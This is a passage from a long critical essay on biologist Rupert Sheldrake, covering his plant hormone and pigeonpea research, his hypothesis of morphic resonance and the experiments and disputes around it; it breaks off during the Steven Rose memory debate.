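# Rupert Sheldrake: his career from plant biology to the criticism of scientific materialism

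## Education and plant research in Cambridge, Malaya and India

Rupert Sheldrake, born in Newark-on-Trent in 1942, is an English biologist who studied plant hormones at Cambridge and crops in India, then proposed that nature has a kind of memory. Plant scientists still cite his hormone work. Most scientists reject the memory hypothesis, and many call it pseudoscience, but his books have been widely read and a few researchers think the idea deserves proper tests.

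Much of the dispute concerns the mechanistic theory of life, the view that physics and chemistry can fully explain organisms, as a machine's parts explain the machine. Most laboratory biology assumes this. Materialism is the broader claim that everything real, including minds, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. Descartes roughly held the first view without the second, treating bodies as machines and minds as something else. Sheldrake came to reject both, and his doubts began with morphogenesis, the process by which a growing organism develops its form.

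### Training

Sheldrake read natural sciences at Clare College, Cambridge, won the university's botany prize in 1962 and took a double first in 1963. He later recalled a course that "essentially denies the life of organisms, but instead treats them as machines", according to *Rupert Sheldrake*, a sympathetic article in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia. Hindsight may have sharpened this recollection. As an undergraduate he also read Goethe, the poet and botanist, and liked the idea of a science that included direct experience of plants and animals.

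A Frank Knox Fellowship then took him to Harvard for 1963–64 to study the history and philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* had come out in 1962. Kuhn argued that scientists work for long periods inside a paradigm, a shared framework that settles which questions are worth asking, and that now and then a rival framework replaces it. The book made an impression on Sheldrake, who concluded that the mechanistic theory was a paradigm too and so might one day give way. (Kuhn's account does not tell a dissenter whether he is early or simply wrong.)

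Back in Cambridge, he studied plant hormones for a doctorate in biochemistry, which accounts date to 1967 or 1968. He also joined the Epiphany Philosophers, a group of philosophers, physicists and mystics with ties to an Anglican monastery. He became a fellow of Clare in 1967 and directed studies there in biochemistry and cell biology. A Royal Society Leverhulme scholarship paid for a year at the University of Malaya in Kuala Lumpur in 1968–69, where he studied rainforest plants. From 1970 to 1973 he held the Royal Society's Rosenheim Research Fellowship, which his best-known laboratory paper acknowledges. The Psi Encyclopedia says in one place that his Clare fellowship ended in 1973 and in another that he resigned in 1974.

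### How auxin gets into a cell and out again

Auxin is a plant hormone, chiefly indole-3-acetic acid, that guides growth and the formation of veins and organs. In stems it travels from cell to cell, from the shoot towards the root. Botanists call this one-way movement polar auxin transport. It must come from the tissue itself, because a cut length of stem passes auxin in that direction and hardly at all in the other. By about 1970 botanists had good measurements of this movement and chemicals that stopped it, but they had not agreed on a mechanism.

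Sheldrake and the Cambridge biochemist Philip Rubery studied how auxin enters and leaves plant cells. They used crown gall cells, plant tumour cells that grow loose in liquid, to avoid the complications of working with a whole stem. They published the results in the journal *Planta* in 1974.

The argument relies on auxin being a weak acid. Each molecule either keeps a hydrogen ion and has no charge, or loses it and becomes negatively charged. Uncharged auxin dissolves in the fatty cell membrane and can diffuse across it, while charged auxin needs a carrier protein to cross. The balance between the two forms depends on acidity. At pH 4.7, the pK of auxin, half the molecules are charged, and each one-unit rise in pH multiplies the ratio of charged to uncharged molecules by ten.

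Now put a cell with an interior at pH 7 into a liquid at pH 5.5, and suppose that only uncharged auxin can cross. Of every 100 auxin molecules in a given volume outside, about 14 are uncharged and 86 charged. Diffusion goes on until the uncharged form is equally concentrated on both sides, so at equilibrium the same volume inside also holds 14 uncharged molecules. But at pH 7 there are some 200 charged molecules for each uncharged one, which makes about 2,730 charged molecules to go with the 14. As a formula:

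concentration inside ÷ concentration outside = (1 + 10^(7 − 4.7)) ÷ (1 + 10^(5.5 − 4.7)) = 200.5 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 27

Auxin enters the cell uncharged and loses its hydrogen ion inside. In an idealised cell, the charged form cannot get back through the membrane, so auxin accumulates. The figure of 27 is an upper limit for such a cell and depends on the acidity outside. At pH 5, the same calculation gives 67. A real cell accumulates less because some of the charged auxin gets out.

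Rubery and Sheldrake found that a carrier moves charged auxin both into and out of the cell. They could distinguish the carrier from diffusion because it has a limited number of binding sites, so its transport levels off as the auxin concentration rises, while diffusion keeps increasing. The carrier worked best at about pH 6 and reached half its maximum rate at auxin concentrations of roughly 1 to 5 micromolar. At first, both the carrier and diffusion bring auxin in. Charged auxin soon becomes more concentrated inside than outside, and the carrier then lets it flow out down this gradient, even as diffusion keeps raising the total inside.

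Two inhibitors helped to separate the steps. The weedkiller 2,4-D, a synthetic auxin, blocked the carrier's uptake of charged auxin and perhaps its release as well. It was not acting merely as an acid, because 3,4-dichlorobenzoic acid, a similar fat-soluble weak acid that is not an auxin, had no effect. TIBA (tri-iodobenzoic acid), which botanists already knew stopped polar (one-way) transport in whole tissues, blocked only the exit of auxin on the carrier. Exit is therefore probably the step that matters for direction.

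That reasoning is the core of the chemiosmotic model. The cell uses energy to keep its surroundings acidic, and auxin then needs no pump because it diffuses in and leaves down its electrochemical gradient. The model explains the direction of transport by placing the exit carriers mainly at one end of the cell, which in a stem is the lower end. Each cell releases auxin at its base and the next cell down takes it up, so the auxin moves towards the root. Crown gall cells floating in a flask could not be used to test this part of the model, because a loose cell has no neighbour below it.

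John Raven independently published the same basic scheme in 1975 and worked out the effect of the voltage across the membrane, which pushes negatively charged auxin outwards. Mary Helen Goldsmith later drew the work together. In *A Retro-Perspective on Auxin Transport*, Geisler (2021) credits her and another group with proposing unevenly distributed carriers, but in *Over 25 years of decrypting PIN-mediated plant development*, Luschnig and Friml (2024) treat the uneven distribution as part of the original hypothesis of Rubery, Sheldrake and Raven. On either account, the Psi Encyclopedia gives Sheldrake and Rubery too much credit when it states that they "discovered the mechanism", because this leaves out at least Raven.

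### Finding the carriers

For two decades nobody knew which proteins the carriers were. The answer came from a mutant of thale cress, *Arabidopsis*, with bare, needle-like flowering stems. Plants grown with a chemical that blocks auxin transport look the same. In 1998 five papers described the family of proteins behind this mutant and some related mutants with faulty root growth. The family was named PIN, from "pin-formed".

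The PIN proteins fitted the model's most specific prediction. PIN1 sits at the lower end of cells in the stem's veins, where auxin flows down, and PIN2 at the upper end of cells in the root's outer layer, where auxin flows up. Position alone is only a correlation, but when researchers altered PIN genes so that the proteins went to the wrong end of the cell, auxin no longer flowed in the usual direction. Luschnig and Friml regard this as the decisive demonstration. Other groups put PIN proteins into yeast, mammalian cells and frog eggs and measured auxin coming out. In 2022 three teams published the structures of PIN1, PIN3 and PIN8, including the pocket that holds a charged auxin molecule.

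The original scheme still needed additions. Geisler notes that at pH 5.5 only about a sixth of the auxin outside a cell is uncharged, so diffusion is a rather weak way for it to enter. Plants also have uptake carriers, the AUX1/LAX family, and another kind of exporter, the ABCB proteins, which use ATP, the cell's fuel, directly. Of some 30 auxin transporters in *Arabidopsis*, Geisler counts 14 that export auxin across the outer membrane, six that import it and ten that move it around inside the cell. He suggests that the model's prediction of mainly exporters may have been wrong.

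Boot, Hille and colleagues (2025) raise a sharper objection, to the role of PIN1 itself. *Mathematical analysis of long-distance polar auxin transport data of pin mutants* argues that the case for PIN proteins in stems rests mostly on correlations, and it reports direct measurements of transport. The team laid 16-millimetre lengths of *Arabidopsis* stem between two wells, put radioactive auxin in one and timed its arrival in the other. If PIN1 is the exit carrier in the 1974 model, a plant without it should move auxin only by diffusion, with no polar transport.

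The *pin1* mutants did show polar auxin transport, but it was slower. Auxin moved at 1.3 to 1.6 centimetres an hour in the groups that included normal plants and at 0.7 to 1.0 in those that included the mutants, which is still within the range for plants in general. Plants engineered to make PIN1 only in the skin of the stem looked normal but also transported auxin slowly, so the mutants' odd shape was not the cause.

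Boot and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model to the data to see which step had changed. They found that charged auxin could leave through the lower end of the cell equally well with and without PIN1, but that auxin's ability to enter the cell was about fourteen times lower without it. They therefore predicted a shortage of uptake carriers, and found that all four AUX1/LAX carrier genes were much less active in the *pin1* mutant. Plants with those four genes knocked out, but with PIN1 presumably intact, had nearly the same impairment in auxin transport.

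Boot and colleagues built their analysis on the chemiosmotic model, including the assumption that charged auxin leaves more easily at one end of the cell. They question whether PIN1 causes this difference in stems, and they suspect that ABCB exporters either cause it or take over when PIN1 is missing. The experiment cannot rule out the second possibility, in which PIN1 could still be the usual carrier in a healthy plant. Both explanations are consistent with the membrane chemistry of 1974.

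### The ageing of cells

In the same year Sheldrake published a single-author paper in *Nature*, "The ageing, growth and death of cells". He proposed that all cells accumulate damaged material they cannot repair or recycle, and that some avoid ageing by growing and dividing, which dilutes the damage. Unequal division is even more effective, because one daughter cell can take most of the damaged material and leave the other clean.

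He returned to the subject 48 years later in *Cellular senescence, rejuvenation and potential immortality*, published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* (Sheldrake, 2022). He describes a disagreement that goes back to two nineteenth-century zoologists. Émile Maupas thought that every cell ages, while August Weismann thought that single-celled organisms and germ cells, the line that produces eggs and sperm, need not. Sheldrake calls these two positions "paradigms", which is again Kuhn's word.

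Much evidence for unequal division had appeared in the meantime, most of it after 2005. The gut bacterium *E. coli* seems to split evenly, but the daughter that inherits the old end of the cell usually gets the clumps of damaged protein and grows more slowly. Budding yeast mothers keep such clumps and die after producing about 24 daughters on average. In people with a disease that fills cells with insoluble protein, researchers found none in the gut's stem cells, even in old patients, but a lot in the short-lived cells that those stem cells produce.

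Cells that divide evenly and never seem to age are hard for the hypothesis to explain. Examples include embryonic stem cells in culture and the HeLa line, which laboratories have grown from one woman's cancer since 1951. Sheldrake suggests that these cells expel their damage in small membrane-bound packets. Many cancer cells do shed such packets in large numbers, and packets from HeLa cells contain unfolded proteins. Nobody has shown that this keeps the cells young, and other factors are involved, including the enzyme that restores the worn ends of chromosomes. The article offers no new data but lists nine ways to test the hypothesis, which relies only on ordinary cell biology. Sheldrake published this mechanistic paper in a leading journal four decades after his break with mechanistic biology.

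### Pigeonpeas

In 1974 Sheldrake moved to Hyderabad to lead the plant physiology work at ICRISAT, the International Crops Research Institute for the Semi-Arid Tropics, which works on crops for poor farmers. He studied tropical legumes, mainly the pigeonpea, a shrubby plant that Indian farmers grow for its seeds. He left the staff in 1978 to write *A New Science of Life* but remained a consultant until 1985.

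Sheldrake, Narayanan and Venkataratnam removed every flower and young pod from pigeonpea plants for up to five weeks. *The effects of flower removal on the seed yield of pigeonpeas* (1979) reports little or no loss of yield, because the plants compensated by flowering for longer. In another set of trials, Narayanan and Sheldrake sowed pigeonpeas in October or November instead of at the start of the monsoon. *Pigeonpea (Cajanus cajan) as a Winter Crop in Peninsular India* reports that the October 1975 sowing yielded about as much as a normal crop, while the November sowing yielded much less.

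The best documented study, *Second harvest yields of medium duration pigeonpeas (Cajanus cajan) in peninsular India* (Venkataratnam and Sheldrake, 1985), examined how much farmers could gain from a second harvest. The pigeonpea is a perennial. Farmers normally cut it down after the December harvest, but a plant left standing will set more pods by March. Venkataratnam and Sheldrake ran nine field experiments over four growing seasons between 1976 and 1981, with three to six replicates of each treatment. Four were on Alfisol, a shallow soil that held less than 100 millimetres of usable water in these fields, and five on Vertisol, a heavy clay that held about 250. On some plots, workers picked the first pods by hand and left the plants whole. On others, they harvested by cutting the plants back to a set height, which agronomists call ratooning. Some plots were irrigated once after the first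 harvest.

Hand-picked plants grown on the shallow soil without irrigation yielded 1,210 kilograms per hectare in the first harvest and 802 in the second, which raised the total by 66 per cent. Plants that had been ratooned, or cut back to regrow, yielded only 421 in the second harvest. They flowered later, when the ground was drier, and more of them died of wilt. One irrigation roughly doubled the second harvest of the hand-picked plants, from 704 to 1,538 kilograms in one season and from 531 to 1,093 in another.

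The clay did worse, with a second harvest only 37 per cent of the first, even though it had more than twice the water. The researchers sprayed plants with phosphate, zinc and other nutrients and saw no significant response, so a deficiency looked unlikely. Their best guess was that the clay tears the roots when it dries and cracks, then pulls at them again when watering makes it swell, but they did not test this directly. They also acknowledged the limits of the work, which came from one site. Most Indian farmers grow pigeonpeas mixed with other crops, and where the plants are sparse, a second harvest may not be worth the labour.

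Later trials used varieties that ripen faster. *Factors affecting growth and yield of short-duration pigeonpea* (1987), by Chauhan, Venkataratnam and Sheldrake, reports 5.2 tonnes per hectare from three successive harvests of the variety ICPL 87 in 1982–83, including 2.2 tonnes from the first. The next two seasons yielded 3.6 tonnes from two harvests and 4.1 tonnes from three.

The Psi Encyclopedia credits Sheldrake with helping to develop "new cropping systems now widely used by farmers". The claims in the research papers are more modest. The 1985 study concludes that second harvests on Alfisols "may have considerable potential", and *A perennial cropping system from pigeonpea grown in post-rainy season* (Chauhan, Venkataratnam and Sheldrake, 1987) describes a system with "good potential" for fields left fallow during the rainy season. These recommendations do not show whether farmers adopted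 the systems.

*Efficiency and Sustainability Gains from Adoption of Short-duration Pigeonpea*, an ICRISAT study by Bantilan and Parthasarathy, reports that farmers widely adopted the fast-ripening varieties and profited from growing a second crop after the rains. That gain comes from rotation, in which the pigeonpea makes way for the next crop, whereas Sheldrake's trials mostly kept the same plants in the ground for another harvest. His experiments may have helped people to manage a crop whose newer varieties spread, but the stronger claim that farmers now widely use systems he helped to design lacks support.

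### Why he gave up on biochemistry

Sheldrake left the Cambridge laboratory while the auxin work was going well. He left partly because of his interest in Indian philosophy and partly because of morphic resonance, an idea he had begun to form in the early 1970s and that his scientific colleagues mostly laughed at. He has also given a scientific reason, which is that the auxin explanation was circular. Auxin helps to make veins and organs, but where it goes depends on cells that already differ from one another and have a top and a bottom. The chemiosmotic model explains how a cell with its carriers at one end moves auxin in one direction, but not how the cell became asymmetrical.

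That was a fair description of the gap in 1974, and biologists have only partly closed it. They now know that an enzyme called PINOID attaches phosphate to PIN proteins, which helps steer them to the upper end of the cell, while proteins without the phosphate tend to go to the lower end. Luschnig and Friml still count only a handful of specific factors that set the direction. But this kind of circularity need not rule out a chemical explanation. One long-standing theory of vein formation holds that a flow of auxin makes its own path easier to follow. If so, a slight initial difference between cells can grow into a vein without a pre-existing plan. Sheldrake, however, decided after nine years on the problem that biochemistry would not explain why living things have the basic shapes they do.

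## A New Science of Life and the hypothesis of morphic resonance

Embryologists had already described the problem that auxin left unsolved. In the 1920s Hans Spemann, Paul Weiss and others began to write of morphogenetic fields, regions of an embryo whose parts develop in a coordinated way. One example is the patch of cells that will become a salamander's foreleg. If an experimenter removes half of the patch, the other half can still grow into a whole leg, so what a cell becomes must depend on its position in the group. Many embryologists used "field" as a description and expected chemistry to explain it one day. Sheldrake sided with the more holistic embryologists, who thought that an organism has an order of its own that a list of its parts would not explain.

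He then wondered how an organism could inherit its fields. In *Scientific Heretic Rupert Sheldrake on Morphic Fields, Psychic Dogs and Other Mysteries*, an interview with the journalist John Horgan in Scientific American, he recalled concluding at Cambridge in 1973 that genes could not carry them. An alternative came to him suddenly, with help from the French philosopher Henri Bergson's *Matter and Memory* (1896). Bergson denied that the brain stores memories as physical traces and thought the past could affect the present directly. Sheldrake extended this idea from minds to bodies, reasoning that a growing plant might draw its form directly from earlier plants rather than from its genes.

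The step about genes is open to doubt, because genes could pass on the field that forms a leg without containing a picture of one. In 1969 the developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert, later one of Sheldrake's main opponents, proposed that a chemical spreading from one side of a tissue could give cells their positions. Cells would develop differently depending on whether its concentration was above or below a threshold. In 1988 researchers found such a chemical in the fruit fly's egg, a protein called Bicoid that is most concentrated at the head end. When they gave the mother extra copies of its gene, the head region of the embryo extended further back. Embryologists who speak of a field today usually mean a pattern of signals and responses like this one, which genes help to set up, whereas Sheldrake means a real influence in its own right, with a history much longer than the organism's.

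Sheldrake wrote up the idea in India after leaving his crop research post. According to the Psi Encyclopedia, he spent a year and a half in Tamil Nadu at the ashram of Bede Griffiths, a Benedictine monk who combined Christian and Indian traditions. *A New Science of Life: The Hypothesis of Formative Causation* came out in 1981.

### From fields to habits

Sheldrake calls the whole hypothesis formative causation, and morphic resonance is its central process. He begins by claiming that a field shapes every self-organising system, whether a molecule, a crystal, a plant or an animal society. In his account, an oak seedling grows into an oak because its field draws it towards the mature form. The field supplies no energy, just as an architect's plan affects the shape of a house without supplying the energy to build it. It acts on events that the laws of physics don't fully determine, making some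 outcomes more likely than others.

Sheldrake proposed that the field gets its own form from earlier systems of the same kind. Past oaks act on the seedling by morphic resonance, and the strength of their influence depends on how similar they are to it, not on distance or how much time has passed. Since no two oaks are alike, he compared their joint effect to a composite photograph, in which many faces are printed over one another so that shared features stay clear and the rest blur.

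Repetition therefore strengthens a form. The more oaks have grown, the more strongly the field shapes the next one to the same pattern. Sheldrake applies this to chemistry and physics too, and concludes that the laws of nature are "more like habits". Very old habits, such as the structure of a hydrogen atom, would by now be so fixed that nobody could tell them from permanent laws. Only new forms and behaviour would visibly change with repetition.

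In this scheme, genes still supply proteins and so affect which field an organism responds to. Sheldrake compares the organism to a television set, which needs the right components to show a programme but does not contain the programme. A mutation can disrupt an organism's form just as a damaged component spoils the picture, but on this view genes are not the source of the form.

The hypothesis has no scale for similarity, so nobody can calculate how strongly one oak should influence another oak or a beech. It gives no physical account of how the influence travels. It also doesn't explain where the first oak came from, since the first of a kind has no predecessors, and Sheldrake acknowledged that formative causation covers only repetition. He had given up on auxin because he found the explanation circular, but morphic resonance is open to a similar objection because it starts from a form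 that already exists.

### McDougall's rats

When Horgan asked Sheldrake for his best evidence, Sheldrake chose rat experiments that had begun some sixty years before his book. William McDougall, professor of psychology at Harvard, wanted to test Lamarckian inheritance, the idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquired in life. He trained rats to escape from a tank of water with two exits, a dim one and a lit one that gave an electric shock. Over the 32 generations on record, the rats made fewer and fewer errors before they learned to choose the dim exit. Selective breeding could not explain this, because the improvement continued even when McDougall bred from the poorer learners.

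McDougall had no untrained line of rats for comparison. Crew (1936), in *A Repetition of McDougall's Lamarckian Experiment*, also objected to his failure to keep pedigrees and individual records, and to the way he presented his data. Crew repeated the experiment in Edinburgh for 18 generations and saw no improvement. Inglis (1981), in *Morphic fields*, a review of Sheldrake's book for the *Spectator*, wrongly wrote that orthodox biologists could find no flaw except the missing comparison line.

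A team at the University of Melbourne ran a much longer test, which Agar, Drummond and colleagues (1954) describe in *Fourth (Final) Report on a Test of McDougall's Lamarckian Experiment*. Over 20 years, they bred 50 generations in two lines from a single pair of rats. In the trained line, every parent had learned the task. In the control line, some litters bred without training and others took the test but left no offspring, so no control rat had a trained ancestor. A rat passed when it had taken the dim exit twelve times in a row, and its score was the number of shocks it received before passing. Of the 4,654 rats that started training, 43 died before they passed.

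A few very slow learners would have distorted an ordinary average. The team therefore ranked the scores of the first thousand control rats, split them into ten classes of about equal size and used the class numbers to compare generations. Class 1 meant five errors or fewer.

Errors fell fairly steadily for 16 generations, rose a little, and fell again until generation 28. So far this looked like McDougall's result, but the control rats improved too. They had no trained ancestors, so they could not have inherited the effects of training, and whatever was helping them could just as well have been helping the trained line. Agar and colleagues concluded that this ruled out McDougall's explanation. (The trained line did do consistently better than the controls between about generations 12 and 28, which they thought mutations might explain. By the last few generations the controls were generally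 ahead.)

Sheldrake sees the same parallel improvement as support for his hypothesis. If rats resonate with all similar rats that learned the task before them, descent should not matter, and the controls should improve along with the trained line. He also told Scientific American that the rats in Edinburgh and Melbourne began more or less where the Harvard rats had left off, as though they had benefited from the Harvard rats' training.

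The results from the later Melbourne generations are hard to reconcile with this. Errors increased markedly over the eight generations after the 28th and stayed high until the 40th. They then fell, but the last six generations did only about as well as generations 13 to 16. By the end, 4,611 rats had learned the task in that laboratory alone. An influence that grows with repetition should have made the last rats the quickest, or at least prevented such a long decline. Sheldrake told Horgan about the improvement in Melbourne but not the reversal.

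Agar and colleagues came to think the colony's health was the main cause of both trends. Less vigorous rats swam slowly and hesitantly, which gave them more time to notice which exit was lit. Mites weakened generation 17, in which 45 rats had an average class of 3.29. After the researchers removed the mites and changed the diet, 35 healthier rats averaged 6.40, a much worse score. The next generations stayed in good condition yet returned to low scores, so at first the team did not believe that health could explain the longer trends.

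They changed their minds after analysing fertility, which they used as a proxy for health because they had not kept proper health records. Over the first 40 generations, the fertility of one generation correlated with the number of errors in the next, at 0.40 in the trained line and 0.42 in the controls. Healthier parents tended to have offspring that learned more slowly, but a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation. Across all 50 generations, the correlation remained significant in the trained line but not in the controls. Health is a plausible explanation for the waves of improvement and decline, but the evidence for it is only moderately strong.

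The different starting points also have ordinary explanations. McDougall found that the strength of the shock considerably affected how fast rats learned, so laboratories with different equipment could easily get different scores. Some rats also avoid light without training. In Crew's experiment, 29 experimental rats and 10 controls passed without a single shock. McDougall published only the average, best and worst scores for each generation, so Agar and colleagues said that nobody could accurately compare the size of the improvement at Harvard with theirs. This weakens any claim that one group of rats took up where another had stopped. To test such a claim, researchers would need to invent a task, measure rats in one city, train others elsewhere on a randomly chosen version of the task, and measure fresh rats in the first city under the same conditions.

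### New crystals

Sheldrake's other main prediction is that a newly made compound should be slow and difficult to crystallise the first time, because it has no earlier crystals to resonate with. Each later batch should crystallise more easily, in every laboratory in the world.

Chemists do find that new compounds often become easier to crystallise, and they have a good explanation for it. Molecules in a solution have to form a small cluster before a crystal can grow. Packing together inside the cluster releases energy in proportion to its volume, but creating its surface costs energy in proportion to its area. For a roughly spherical cluster, the break-even size is

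critical radius = 2 × surface energy per unit area ÷ energy released per unit volume

Smaller clusters tend to dissolve and larger ones tend to grow. A large enough cluster may take a long time to form in a solution by chance. A speck of existing crystal removes this delay, and such specks can travel on dust, clothing and equipment. Chemists also get better at purifying the compound and choosing a solvent.

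The HIV drug ritonavir shows the power of seeding. Two years after the drug's launch in 1996, a more stable and less soluble crystal form appeared in production. This form spread between sites, and the manufacturer, Abbott, could no longer make the original form wherever the new one had been. If repetition determined which form crystallized, the original should have had the advantage, because Abbott had been making it in bulk. The new form replaced it because it was more stable and its seeds were widespread. Chemists later made the original form again under controlled conditions.

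Sheldrake could reply that both forms have fields and that stability matters too. In a cleaner test, researchers would seal identical solutions of a new compound in containers, keep out airborne particles, and check whether the solutions crystallise sooner after a distant laboratory has made a large quantity of it. If they did so repeatedly, seeding would be a poor explanation.

### "A book for burning?"

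John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, did not think tests of this sort would settle anything. His editorial of 24 September 1981, "A book for burning?", called Sheldrake's argument "an exercise in pseudo-science" and complained that the book gave magic a place in scientific discussion. Scientific American quotes him as calling the book "the best candidate for burning there has been for many years". But he opposed burning it and wanted it put among the literature of intellectual aberrations. The Psi Encyclopedia reports that he declared it a "book for burning", omitting the title's question mark and his opposition to burning the book.

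Several readers wrote to *Nature* to object, including Brian Josephson, a Cambridge physicist and Nobel laureate. He criticised Maddox for refusing to consider that there might be real physical facts that current scientific descriptions don't cover. His point about open-mindedness is fair, but it gives no reason to think that morphic resonance is one of those facts.

Maddox was harsher in a 1994 BBC documentary. He said that the book would be a candidate for burning if society allowed it, that Sheldrake was offering magic instead of science, and that one could condemn this in the language the popes had used against Galileo, because it was heresy. By 1999 he considered the 1981 editorial "injudicious", though he had not changed his opinion of the book. He noted that Sheldrake's publicists had been delighted, since the editorial's title let them present *Nature* as a censor.

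Maddox's substantive charge was that the hypothesis is not falsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would show it to be false. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that such claims do not belong to science. Maddox called Sheldrake's proposed experiments slow and impractical, and said that a believer could always explain a disappointing result by invoking another morphogenetic field.

However, the predictions about rats and crystals are specific enough to be proved wrong. If a randomly chosen task gets no easier for other rats after thousands of distant rats have learned it, the prediction is wrong. James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, wrote in *Nature* ten years later that formative causation does make testable predictions, but that nobody had yet reported anything to divert mainstream science.

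Maddox had a stronger case about the hypothesis as a whole. It gives no scale for similarity and no expected size for the effect, so a supporter can explain a failed test by saying that the animals were too different, that the effect was too small to detect, or that older habits had masked it. Scientists also add assumptions to protect established theories, but those theories usually make numerical predictions elsewhere that limit what can be added. With the Melbourne results, for example, anyone who counts the falling errors as evidence for morphic resonance should say in advance what a later rise would mean.

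In *The Presence of the Past* (1988), Sheldrake extended the hypothesis of morphic resonance to memory, instinct, societies and culture, and collected more evidence that he thought supported it. The chemist David Jones complained in *The Times* that the idea was so "vast and formless" that it could explain anything.

### DNA and a case of port

Other critics called morphic resonance a return to vitalism, the doctrine that a special non-physical agent directs living matter. Vitalism's best-known modern defender was the embryologist Hans Driesch, who in the 1890s separated the first cells of sea urchin embryos and found that each could grow into a complete larva. Driesch could not imagine a machine that did this, so he credited a directing agent he called entelechy. In 1983 the geneticist Brian Charlesworth wrote in the *Guardian* that vitalistic and Lamarckian ideas had repeatedly failed the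 test of experiment. Sheldrake's fields are not strictly vitalist, because in his theory they shape crystals as well as organisms. But they share entelechy's main weakness, which is that biologists know nothing about the agent apart from the result it is supposed to produce.

Wolpert, by contrast, argued that molecules would be enough to explain development. In a recording for Web of Stories, he said that the future of cell biology lay in simulating how proteins interact and which genes they turn on and off. Once biologists could do that, he said, they would be able to use an organism's genome to predict how it will develop.

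In *What can DNA tell us?*, Sheldrake (2009) replied that the difficulty begins with the proteins. A gene specifies a chain of amino acids, which then folds into a complicated shape. The chain of ribonuclease, a small enzyme, could take more than 10⁴⁰ shapes, and trying them at random would take billions of years. He said nobody had managed to calculate the right one from the bottom up.

Ribonuclease was an unlucky example for Sheldrake to choose, because around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen had unfolded the enzyme in a test tube and found that it refolded by itself and worked again. Proteins do not search for their shape at random, because partial folds that lower the energy tend to last and limit which folds can follow. Since 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of many proteins from their sequences almost as accurately as experiments do, although it learned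 from structures that scientists had already measured and does not carry out the physical calculation Sheldrake had in mind.

Sheldrake claims more broadly that genes let organisms make proteins but contain no program or blueprint, and so do not explain how embryos develop. Many biologists would also reject the word "blueprint", because no part of the genome corresponds to a finished leg and an embryo also depends on the contents of the egg. But genes do more than supply material. A mutation in a single fruit fly gene, *Antennapedia*, can put legs on the head where the antennae should be. Sheldrake's explanation is that genes of this kind change which field the tissue responds to. The television analogy can be made to fit almost any discovery about genes in this way, which makes it difficult to test against the molecular explanation.

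The two men turned their disagreement into a bet, and Edge's *The Genome Wager* (2009) gives the terms. Wolpert bet that by 1 May 2029, given the genome of a fertilised animal or plant egg, scientists would be able to predict "all the details" of the resulting organism in at least one case, including any abnormalities. Sheldrake bet that they would not. They agreed that if the outcome is unclear, they will ask the Royal Society to decide.

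Wolpert needs only one species, and the obvious candidate is the nematode worm *C. elegans*, whose adult hermaphrodite has 959 body cells that arise by nearly the same sequence of divisions every time. But "all the details" is a strict condition. Genetically identical worms differ in some of the connections between their nerve cells, partly because of chance events during growth, which can't be predicted from a genome. Sheldrake could therefore win the bet even if morphic resonance does not exist. If he loses, his view that genes cannot account for form will be much harder to defend. Wolpert died in 2021. The stake is a case of Quinta do Vesuvio 2005, a port that should be at its best when the bet comes due.

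## Experiments on morphic resonance and telepathy

The rat and crystal cases that Sheldrake cited as evidence for morphic resonance were old ones he had reinterpreted. After 1981, he and others began designing experiments to test whether people and animals learn something more easily because many others have already learned it. From the 1990s, he worked more on telepathy and the sense of being stared at. He attributes these to morphic fields too, but telepathy could be real without morphic resonance, so evidence for one would not establish the other.

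### Nursery rhymes, hidden pictures and Wordle

The magazine New Scientist sponsored a competition for the best test of morphic resonance, and the winning entry used Turkish nursery rhymes. People who knew no Turkish would try to memorise a real rhyme, which generations of Turkish children had learned, and an invented one. If morphic resonance exists, the real rhyme should be easier to memorise. But it might be easier anyway, because traditional rhymes may have survived by being easy to remember. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, whose proposal about babies' behaviour came second, found that the results did not support morphic resonance.

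Sheldrake also used hidden pictures, which look like meaningless blotches until someone points out the object in them. He tested people abroad on two pictures, had one revealed on British television, and then tested more people. The Co-Intelligence Institute's *More on Morphogenetic Fields*, a favourable summary, reports that two million viewers saw the broadcast and that people around the world then recognised the televised picture more often but did no better with the other.

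The BBC test had a more mixed result. *Memory In Nature* (Black, Butzer and Sheldrake, 2026) reports that more Europeans recognised the picture after the broadcast, but North Americans did not improve. Sheldrake suggested that Europeans were more "in phase" with the British audience because the time difference between them was smaller. This is hard to reconcile with his theory, in which neither distance nor time weakens the influence. Word of the answer could also have reached Europeans more easily.

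Later learning experiments have had mixed results. The psychologist Arden Mahlberg found in 1987 that people learned real Morse code more accurately than a version with the dots and dashes reassigned, and that later participants learned the new version better than earlier ones had. Dienes found in 1994 that people responded faster to nonsense words that earlier participants had seen more often, but the effect was not significant when he repeated the experiment. Robbins and Roe reported that people who knew no Chinese recognised more real characters than fake ones, but a repeat in 2011 found the opposite. Vernon, Hitchman and Roe tested this again ten years later in *An implicit and explicit assessment of morphic resonance theory using Chinese characters*, and their participants preferred the fake characters.

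The Wordle study has by far the largest samples. Wordle gives players six guesses at a five-letter word and sets a new word each day. Millions of people play, so each word should get easier as the day goes on. Black and colleagues first asked players for their scores, and in 332 responses found no significant relation to the time of day. They then used WordleBot, a New York Times tool that gives the results of a large random sample of players. Over 12 days, 0.60 per cent of morning players and 0.70 per cent of evening players got the word on their first guess. The difference is tiny, but the samples averaged about 640,000 players in the morning and 1.7 million in the evening. With numbers like these, it came to more than eight standard errors. (A standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.)

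About seven months later the team repeated the comparison over 30 days, and the first-guess rate fell from 0.56 per cent in the morning to 0.53 per cent in the evening. Evening players were behind at every stage from the first guess to the sixth, and the difference was significant at five of the six. Morning and evening players may differ, and some players cheat. In samples this large, such small biases can produce a significant result in either direction. Black and colleagues suggest that conscious reasoning may mask a subtle effect, though they accept that morphic resonance may not be at work.

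### Steven Rose and the day-old chicks

The most closely argued test grew out of a newspaper dispute about memory, which Hlavac (2022) reconstructs in *Fighting for Closure*. In April 1988 Sheldrake wrote in the Guardian that the storage of memories in the brain was only a theory. He pointed out that animals can still do what they have learned after losing the part of the brain that supposedly held the memory, and proposed that memory depends on morphic resonance instead. Steven Rose, a neurobiologist at the Open University who studied memory in chicks, replied that Sheldrake was ignoring a great deal of evidence that learning changes particular brain cells. Sheldrake answered that Rose could explain away any missing memory trace by supposing a back-up elsewhere in the brain.

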